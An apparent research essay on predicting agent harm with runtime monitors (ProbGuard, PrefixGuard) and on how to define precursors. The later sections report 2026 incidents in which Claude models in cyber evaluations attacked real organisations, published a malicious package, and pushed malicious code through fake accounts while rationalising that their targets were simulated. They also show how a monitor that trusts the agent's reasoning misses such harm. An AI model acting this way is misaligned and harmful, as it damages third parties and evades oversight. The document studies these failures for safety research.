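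Such jumps occur partly because the state has only a few possible values. In the left turn, a car moving at less than 0.5 metres per second had an estimated collision risk of 47% if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority was ahead, and 57% if a vehicle with priority was ahead. The probabilities of staying safe were therefore 53% and 43%, so a threshold of 0.3 flags neither state, 0.5 flags only the second, and 0.7 flags both.

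Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. The choice of training runs may also have contributed, because the scenarios came from a tool for generating traffic violations. Training on them could make a state look more dangerous than it is in ordinary traffic.

They also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. With ProbGuard set to 0.3 and REDriver at its strictest setting, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two of the seven scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. They reported false alarms for ProbGuard but not for REDriver, so the warning times do not show which monitor is better.

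### Stopping or warning a household agent

The second test used a language-model agent, GPT-4o mini, on simulated household tasks. When ProbGuard raised an alarm, it either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's input. The warning gave the relevant safety rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction, and the agent then chose its next action.

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
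|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so every run appears to have been either unsafe or complete. If so, stopping at 0.9 prevented 94% of the unsafe runs but also cut short 82% of those that would have finished safely. Stopping at 0.3 prevented 28% of the unsafe runs and cut short 18% of the safe ones. The results at the four stopping thresholds imply an AUROC of about 0.63, not far above chance.

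The predicates may have left out something decisive, or the outcome may still have been undetermined when the alarm sounded. Re-running saved states, as in the histogram test, would distinguish between these explanations. The first explanation is plausible because the model ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its choices.

Warning the agent worked better than stopping it. Warnings prevented 65% of the unsafe runs and lost 20% of the completed tasks. However, a warned agent no longer follows the policy that produced the training runs. ProbGuard does not update its chain during use, so after the first warning its probabilities still describe an unwarned agent.

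### What the statistical guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, the chain's estimate of safety is probably close to the true value. In the case they analyse, the error is at most ε = 0.1 with at least 95% confidence. The proof has three steps:

1. If the record contains enough visits to each state, every estimated transition probability is within ε / B of the true one.
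2. The error in the probability of staying safe is at most B times the largest error in a transition probability. B is a number calculated from the chain.
3. The final error is therefore at most B × ε / B = ε.

For the household chains, B is between 1 and 481, and the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, B is between 10 million and 100 million, because a car stays in the same state in almost every control cycle. Suppose that in each cycle a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of colliding, the same chance of reaching safety, and otherwise stays where it is. Its risk of eventually colliding is 50%, but overestimating the chance of a collision in each cycle by 1 in 100,000 raises the estimated risk to 67%.

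For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore turn to a weaker guarantee, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs per driving scenario or household task, so neither guarantee applies to the results. They acknowledge this but argue that the monitor was useful even with so little data.

The guarantee limits only the error from having too few runs. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour is a true Markov chain on the chosen predicates, but no such chain exists if the predicates mix situations that develop differently. No amount of data corrects the resulting error. In the earlier stove example, the one-state chain gave a risk of 10.7% with one minute left, when the true risk was 80%. Predicates that omit the server would likewise give a risk of 9% at the delete screen, even after a million runs.

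Wang and colleagues list the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their conclusions, because a coarse description may omit delayed effects or behaviour that depends on history. They do not correct for this, but suggest that future work develop better ways to discover predicates and refine the states.

### Putting time back into the state

ProbGuard can include one kind of history. Many traffic laws set a deadline, such as moving off within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. For each of these laws, Wang and colleagues add a small automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For the green-light law, the automaton starts in "idle". When the light turns green and the way is clear, it counts down from 100 control cycles of a tenth of a second each. If the car moves off in time, it returns to "idle". Otherwise, it enters "violation"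 and stays there. The monitor's state then consists of the predicates' values and the automaton's current state.

The stove example needs the same addition. The predicate "away for at least the permitted time" changes only when the robot breaks the rule, so all the earlier minutes away fall in one cell. A ten-minute countdown, like the clock in the earlier calculation, separates those minutes and gives the correct 80% with one minute left.

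This works because the robot is equally likely to return in every minute. The countdown shows how much time is left, but not how the agent's behaviour changes with time. Suppose instead that every errand takes exactly eight minutes, so the robot never breaks the ten-minute rule. The pooled record shows one return for every eight minutes away, a chance of 0.125 per minute. The estimated risk is then 0.875¹⁰, or 26%, when the robot leaves, and 0.875³, or 67%, with three minutes left, just before it returns. With θ at 0.7, the monitor would raise a false alarm on every errand. To prevent this, the engineer would have to estimate the chance of returning separately for each minute, which takes more data.

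### Categories learned from outcomes

PrefixGuard does not need an expert to choose predicates. It processes each step of a run in four stages:

1. A parser sorts the step into seven fields, including the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model proposes the parser once, after reading 12 sample steps.
2. A standard formula turns this text into 4,096 numbers, based on how often words and pairs of words occur in it.
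3. A small neural network assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 event categories, which have no predefined meaning.
4. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size memory after every step, estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within H more steps.

The networks in the last two stages train together, so the categories come to group steps that matter similarly for predicting failure. The training labels come only from each run's final outcome. With H = 3, the last four steps of a failed run count as dangerous and all its earlier steps as safe. If a 20-step run fails because of a mistake at step 5, steps 17 to 20 are labeled dangerous and step 5 is labeled safe. The monitor therefore learns to recognize the approaching end of a failed run, which may come well after the point of no return. With H = ∞, every step of a failed run counts as dangerous, so the monitor learns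 to predict eventual failure.

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on recorded runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agent programs and 39 language models. They used conformal calibration on successful runs to set each alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. The table gives the results for H = 3. The last column shows the average share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

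| Benchmark | False alarms | Failures caught | Share of run left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |

Averaged over all values of H, the share of failures that PrefixGuard caught ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. On τ²-Bench, false alarms exceeded the 10% budget at every horizon, which can happen because the calibration limits them only on average. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well the monitor would do on new tasks.

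Huang and colleagues compare the monitors by AUPRC, which measures how well a monitor's scores rank dangerous steps above safe ones, with 100 points for a perfect ranking. A network that received only each step's tool and status scored 12.0 to 21.9 points lower, depending on the benchmark, than a similar network that received the step's full text. In the delete example, the tool and status could be the same on both servers, while the arguments might include the server's address.

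### When the order of events helps

To test whether the order of events matters, Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with a network that receives the average of all the steps so far. The average includes information from the whole history but discards the order of events. Keeping the order helped on two benchmarks and appeared to hurt on the other two. The table shows the differences in AUPRC points.

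| Benchmark | PrefixGuard, compared with the averaging network | Recurrent network without event categories, compared with the averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| SkillsBench | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| TerminalBench | −1.8 | −0.5 |
| τ²-Bench | −2.4 | 0.0 |

The last column suggests that the event categories, rather than the order of events, caused most of the losses. The averaging network received all 4,096 numbers for each step, while PrefixGuard's recurrent network received only the probabilities of 16 or 32 categories. When the recurrent network also received all 4,096 numbers, its disadvantage disappeared on τ²-Bench and shrank on TerminalBench.

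History becomes more useful when each event carries less information. In another test, both networks received event categories, but the network without a memory received only the category of the latest event. The network with a memory did better in 21 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon.

### Merging histories by risk

A recurrent network's memory is hard to inspect, so PrefixGuard also builds an automaton from the event categories. It starts with a tree in which every distinct sequence of events has its own state, and merges states whose observed risks are close. Two histories that occurred n₁ and n₂ times can share a state if their risks differ by at most

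1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

and if the same test holds after each further event that both have in common. This is a statistical relative of lumpability, although it compares risks and not the chances of moving to each cell.

The rule merges rare histories more readily than common ones. For example, runs that show the login banner have a 42% risk and runs that do not have a 2% risk, a difference of 0.40. In a sample of 1,000 runs, 170 show the banner and 830 do not. The largest difference permitted for a merge is then 0.15, so the two histories stay separate. In a sample of 100 runs, 17 show the banner and 83 do not, and the permitted difference rises to 0.48. The two histories can then merge, and the risk assigned to both returns to 9%.

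The automata had between 5.0 and 32.3 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and retained 90.9% of the recurrent network's AUPRC. But a good ranking does not guarantee a usable alarm, and on WebArena no automaton ever raised one when Huang and colleagues set a threshold on its own risk estimates. They had 136 successful runs for calibration, so the 10% budget allowed alarms in at most 12. In every automaton, at least 15 of those runs passed through the riskiest state, so flagging that state alone would have exceeded the budget.

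The riskiest state was a mixed cell, and splitting it can help. On SkillsBench, a stricter merging rule produced automata with 80 to 167 states, up from 9 to 14. The number of automata that never raised an alarm fell from 13 of 24 to one.

A designer can also split states by adding a rule, as ProbGuard does with its countdown. On τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues added a rule that an agent should look something up between any two changes. This split one state with an overall risk of 14% into histories with risks of 10% (no breach), 16% (a change still awaiting a lookup) and 31% (breach). The AUPRC rose from 45.7 to 51.0.

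However, the rule depends on the learned categories, which do not always match its wording. In one run counted as a breach, the second "change" was a call that only checked whether a phone could send picture messages. PrefixGuard had put this check in the same category as rebooting the phone.

### Successful runs that broke a rule

A monitor trained on outcomes learns to predict whatever the outcome label records. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs for an online shop against five rules, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. PrefixGuard's training labels mark every step of such a run as safe. If breaking a rule made success more likely, the monitor could even learn to use the breach as a sign of safety.

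Not all of these breaches did harm. The shop's software rejected at least one of the agent's requests in 16 of the 21 runs, which suggests that it blocked at least one forbidden operation in each of them. In one successful run, for example, the agent exchanged a pair of boots and then tried to return other items from the same order, which the shop's rules no longer allowed. The software rejected the return. Another agent made the same two requests in the opposite order, so it could not make the exchange, which the customer cared about more.

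The share of successful runs that include a violation depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right final state but the agent breaks a policy, misreports a fact, claims to have done something it has not, or ignores the user's wishes or questions. On an earlier version of the same benchmark, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but less often when corrupt successes did not count (16% against 27%).

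A language model judged these runs. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline runs that it had flagged and agreed with at least about 94% of its verdicts for each model. This check could not find violations the judge had missed. They also note that their test treats all violations as equally serious.

Some violations are trivial. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and received a perfect score. The paper's tool found that the agent had also told the customer her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. More seriously, the agent had not checked that the cancellations had gone through. Labelling every such breach as harm would make the dangerous runs hard to find among the harmless ones.

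Hand-chosen features can have the same problem with labels. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that issues warnings for signs such as repeated actions, searches that find nothing new and strings of tool errors. In 165 runs on research questions, 56 of the 67 runs that failed to produce a usable answer had a warning. Judging from their figures, 27 of the other 98 runs did too. But "usable" meant only that the agent had submitted an answer it marked as usable. When Li and colleagues had a language model check 30 of these answers, it judged 12 correct. An agent that goes straight to a wrong answer shows none of the warning signs and counts as a success.

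### What each description can flag

ProbGuard and PrefixGuard have different blind spots, because one depends on an expert's list of predicates and the other on recorded outcomes.

| Danger | ProbGuard | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that often precedes failure but that no expert has listed | No | Yes, if the training runs include enough examples |
| A rule broken in runs that count as successes | Yes, if an expert defines the breach as unsafe and the predicates show it coming | Only if someone adds a check for that rule |
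| A harm that never occurred in the recorded runs | It can assign a small probability if the designer has marked the move as possible | No |
| A production server identified only in a file that the agent has not opened | Yes, if a predicate reads the file | No |

The last row shows an advantage of predicates that has little to do with probability. ProbGuard's predicates can describe the agent's surroundings as well as its log, so an engineer can connect a predicate directly to the server's settings. A program that learns from logs cannot recover a fact that the logs do not contain, however many categories it uses.

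Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured how often agents break policies that depend on facts they cannot see. In one example, a user asks an agent to share a folder of welcome documents with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains salary guidance that only managers and personnel staff may see, but nothing in the conversation or the tool's replies indicates this. Each of five language models attempted 60 risky tasks of this kind and broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of them.

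Wu and Gong compared two checkers on all 600 runs, half of them on harmless versions of the tasks. One checked only the content of what the agent was about to send or do, and classified 68.8% of the runs correctly. The other used a database of people, documents and permissions, and simulated the action's effect on it. It classified 93.0% correctly. The database came with the benchmark and contained the facts that decided each case, whereas a real company's records may be incomplete or out of date.

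## Whose state counts: the world's, the agent's or the monitor's

In Wu and Gong's example, the salary guidance in the welcome folder is part of the world's state but not the agent's. It is part of the monitor's state only if the monitor can look up the file's permissions. The moment before the agent shares the folder may therefore be a precursor or not, depending on whose state the definition uses, and there is an argument for each choice.

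### The world's state

1. Harm is an event in the world: the run enters the set B of bad world states.
2. Once the policy is fixed, the world state (including the agent's memory) determines the probability of entering B.
3. A precursor is a state from which harm is sufficiently likely.

A situation can therefore be a precursor regardless of what anyone knows about it. The delete command carries a 90% risk on a production server even if the agent, its user and its monitor all mistake the server for a test machine.

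Nobody can see the full world state while the agent is running, so nobody can apply this definition in real time, but it can still be used afterwards to evaluate monitors. Doctors define some diseases by what a tissue sample shows under a microscope, and use that standard to find out how well a cheaper test works. Similarly, investigators can establish after a run which server the agent was on, label the run, and count how many dangerous situations a monitor missed.

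### The agent's state

1. The agent chooses its actions from its internal state, which consists of its log and whatever it computes from the log.
2. Two situations that produce the same internal state therefore lead to the same action probabilities.
3. The harm in question comes about through the agent's actions.

To predict what an agent will do, we should look at its representation of the world and ignore facts that have never reached it. For example, a server's name cannot make an agent cautious if the agent has not read that name.

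However, if risk is measured by the agent's own beliefs, a confident but mistaken agent will appear safe. Suppose an agent believes there is a 1% chance that its target is real, and attacking a real target would certainly do harm. The agent would estimate a 1% risk of harm from attacking, but if the target is real, the risk is 100%.

We can define a precursor by the agent's state without accepting the agent's own estimate of the risk. Suppose an agent is sure that its target is simulated and is about to attack it. We can count how often agents in that state are wrong, and if the target is real in 5 of 100 such runs, the risk is 5%. Calculating that figure requires facts about the targets as well as the agent's state.

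It is also unclear what counts as the agent's representation. A language model's written reasoning, its answer to a direct question and its activations can all conflict, and its next action may not follow from any one of them.

### The monitor's state

1. A monitor's alarm can depend only on what the monitor receives and computes.
2. The purpose of defining precursors is to give warnings.
3. A distinction that the monitor cannot compute makes no difference to any warning.

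On this view, a precursor is a situation in which the monitor's estimate of risk passes the threshold. The definition is easy to apply, but it makes the existence of precursors depend on what the monitor can see and whether it is running. The monitor that sees only the delete screen never raises an alarm at a 20% threshold, so none of the 90 harmful runs would contain a precursor.

We can instead define precursors using the best estimate that *any* monitor could make from the data within reach, so that ignoring data no longer makes a precursor disappear. But someone has to decide which data are within reach. The agent's log surely is, and the server's settings probably are. The more sources we include, the closer this definition comes to using the world's state.

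### Real targets in a simulated exercise

A series of incidents in 2026 lets us test these answers, because the key question in each was whether the agent's target was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that had built the tests, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

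The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library, from which 15 real systems installed it. Early on it reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.
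- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents to the agent's state, specifically the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It judged this closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a fault in how people had set up and run the test) than to an alignment failure in the models. On this explanation, the false belief was the precursor, and correcting it would have prevented the harm. The explanation already fitted Opus 4.7 less well, because that model correctly believed the company was real. Any false belief it had was about whether it had permission.

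Under a definition based on the world's state, the precursor would come earlier. The open connection raised the risk of harm as soon as each test began, before the model had formed any belief about it. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection, so under a definition based on what they were monitoring, there would have been no precursor at that point.

Labelling the runs afterwards proved difficult even with complete records. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found the three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

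### From mistaken belief to discounted evidence

In September Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because the claim relied on the models' own accounts of their beliefs. Its new assessment found two faults, "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

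The clearest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had described only 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest. The log therefore contained the decisive information in a form the model could interpret, but that information was lost at a later stage.

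The model's answers also changed over the run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real. This suggests that the plan shaped the model's belief at least as much as the reverse.

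This does not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no sign in its reasoning that it knew it was being misleading. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, a tool that translates activations into text produced output suggesting they were real. But such tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

In the reassessment, the researchers also gave the internal research model less credit for stopping. When they restarted it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic points out that if the chances are not independent, the model might continue indefinitely.

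### Does belief lead to harm?

The July explanation implies that evidence changes the model's actions by changing its beliefs. To test this, Anthropic edited the records of the incidents, had the models continue from the edited versions, and compared what they did.

| Model | Edit to the record | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | Went ahead in about 45% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet is real | Went ahead in about 45% |
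| Mythos 5 | An explicit notice that the address is on the public internet | Never went ahead by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Internal model | None | Stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal model | Details changed to make the company look fictional | Stopped in 0% |
| Internal model | A thought inserted in its reasoning that the situation is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's system in 69% |
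| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is years old | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access is not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the user forbidding access | Acted in 0% |

The internal model's belief about its target clearly affected its actions, at least when the researchers wrote that belief into its reasoning. For Opus 4.7, the relevant belief was about permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised to use the system, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation.

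Mythos 5's results are the hardest to reconcile with the July explanation. The clues raised the share of replays in which its output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead just as often as without them.

This does not rule out a role for belief. Suppose a model goes ahead unless p × L is greater than 1, where p is the probability it gives to the target being real, and L is how bad it considers harming a real target compared with failing its task. If L is 20, the model stops once p passes 5%, but if L is 1.1, it stops only once p passes 91%. Clues that raise p from 5% to 60% would stop a model with an L of 20 but not one with an L of 1.1. An explicit notice could stop both by raising p above 91%.

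Biased reasoning can keep p, the model's estimate of the chance of real harm, too low. A reckless model gives that harm too little weight, which amounts to a low L. Either fault can lead to the same attack, but they need different remedies. Better evidence is enough for a model that weighs evidence fairly and cares about the harm. Mythos 5 seems to have had both faults. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

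The internal model's main fault seems to have been bias. In 225 of 300 answers it wrote that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually arguing that this target was simulated. This reasoning may have depended on having no other way to finish. When the researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of losing its original target.

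Knowing which facts are in an agent's log is not enough to predict its conduct either. In another test, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came in between. "The log contains the reminder" is therefore a mixed cell, and a useful description of the agent would have to include how recently it read the reminder.

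### Telling the model that the target is real

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July, though this time the internet access was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-hosting website GitHub and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The model continued the attack after writing in its reasoning, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

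Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested for the Institute whether clearer information would have stopped it. They worked as follows:

1. They took the run at the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and compacted its history into a summary.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the people involved.
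3. They added up to 16 edits stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, 25 times for each number of edits they tried. Another program made up the replies from the internet, so nobody was at risk.
5. They separately asked the model whether the attack was in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

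It took about four edits for most of the model's answers to call the attack harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16 edits, the model still continued the attack in all 25 replays. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be lower than 100%, but if it were below 89%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no exceptions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also repeated that the people were real and out of scope. The attack continued in 3 of 25 replays. Adding an order had a large effect, while stating the facts alone had none. Similarly, permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether the situation was real.

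These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit notice stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic inserted its notice just before the model committed to the plan, whereas the Institute edited a long summary of an attack already under way. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

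Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn in the 25 replays with all the edits. Its answers described the maintainer as simulated more often as the attack went on. New evidence does not explain this change, since a language model that reviewed the tool results found that they pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the replays and towards such a link in only one.

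Like Mythos 5, other models gave answers that diverged from their actions. Six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. An agent's apparent beliefs therefore depend partly on the question, which is a problem for any definition that relies on the agent's answers.

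Given the same log, different models also take different actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### When the replay is itself a simulation

The target was simulated in all these replays. The researchers changed what the model read about the world, so the results show how the model's information affects its behavior. They cannot show how it would behave in a real setting with features that an edited record does not reproduce.

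If the model notices that the replay is an imitation, it may go ahead with the action because it correctly concludes that nobody will be hurt, and the replay would then overestimate the danger. The replay would underestimate the danger if the model held back because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in 100 invented scenarios in which a model could attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in less than 10%. The researchers therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident.

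Newer Claude models did much better. Opus 5 tried to deliver an attack in 1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Both also mentioned the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, so the researchers cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that do not look like tests. For example, if a model suspects a test in 80% of runs, never attacks in those, and attacks in 6% of all runs, then it attacks in 30% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, which is the figure that matters for real use.

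We cannot solve this by counting only the runs in which the model mentions no suspicion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose of the test, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. Some of those answers may reflect suspicions it already had but had not expressed, while others may have been prompted only by the question.

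We also cannot dismiss harmful conduct whenever a model says that its surroundings are simulated. In simulated exercises built by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, but it mistakenly said the same thing in the real incidents. "The model says that this is a simulation" is therefore another mixed cell, containing both simulated and real situations.

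Such statements also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for internal use of its models. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### A monitor that accepts the agent's account

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistaken beliefs. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reviews records after the event would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. When it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

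Blackwell's result implies that extra information should never make an ideal monitor worse. This monitor did worse because it took the model's claim as a fact about the world rather than only about the model. But hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always help. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone, and it caught the incident from the reasoning only because the model had noticed the harm and put it into words. A monitor that reviewed each record both with and without the reasoning, and raised an alarm if either review found a problem, would have caught both incidents, but probably with more false alarms.

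A monitor can also check the hidden variable directly. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. This check does not depend on what the model believes or how it explains itself. It would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, because its models were supposed to have internet access. A monitor there would have had to compare each action with a list of permitted targets. Anthropic's tests had no such list either, as none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope.
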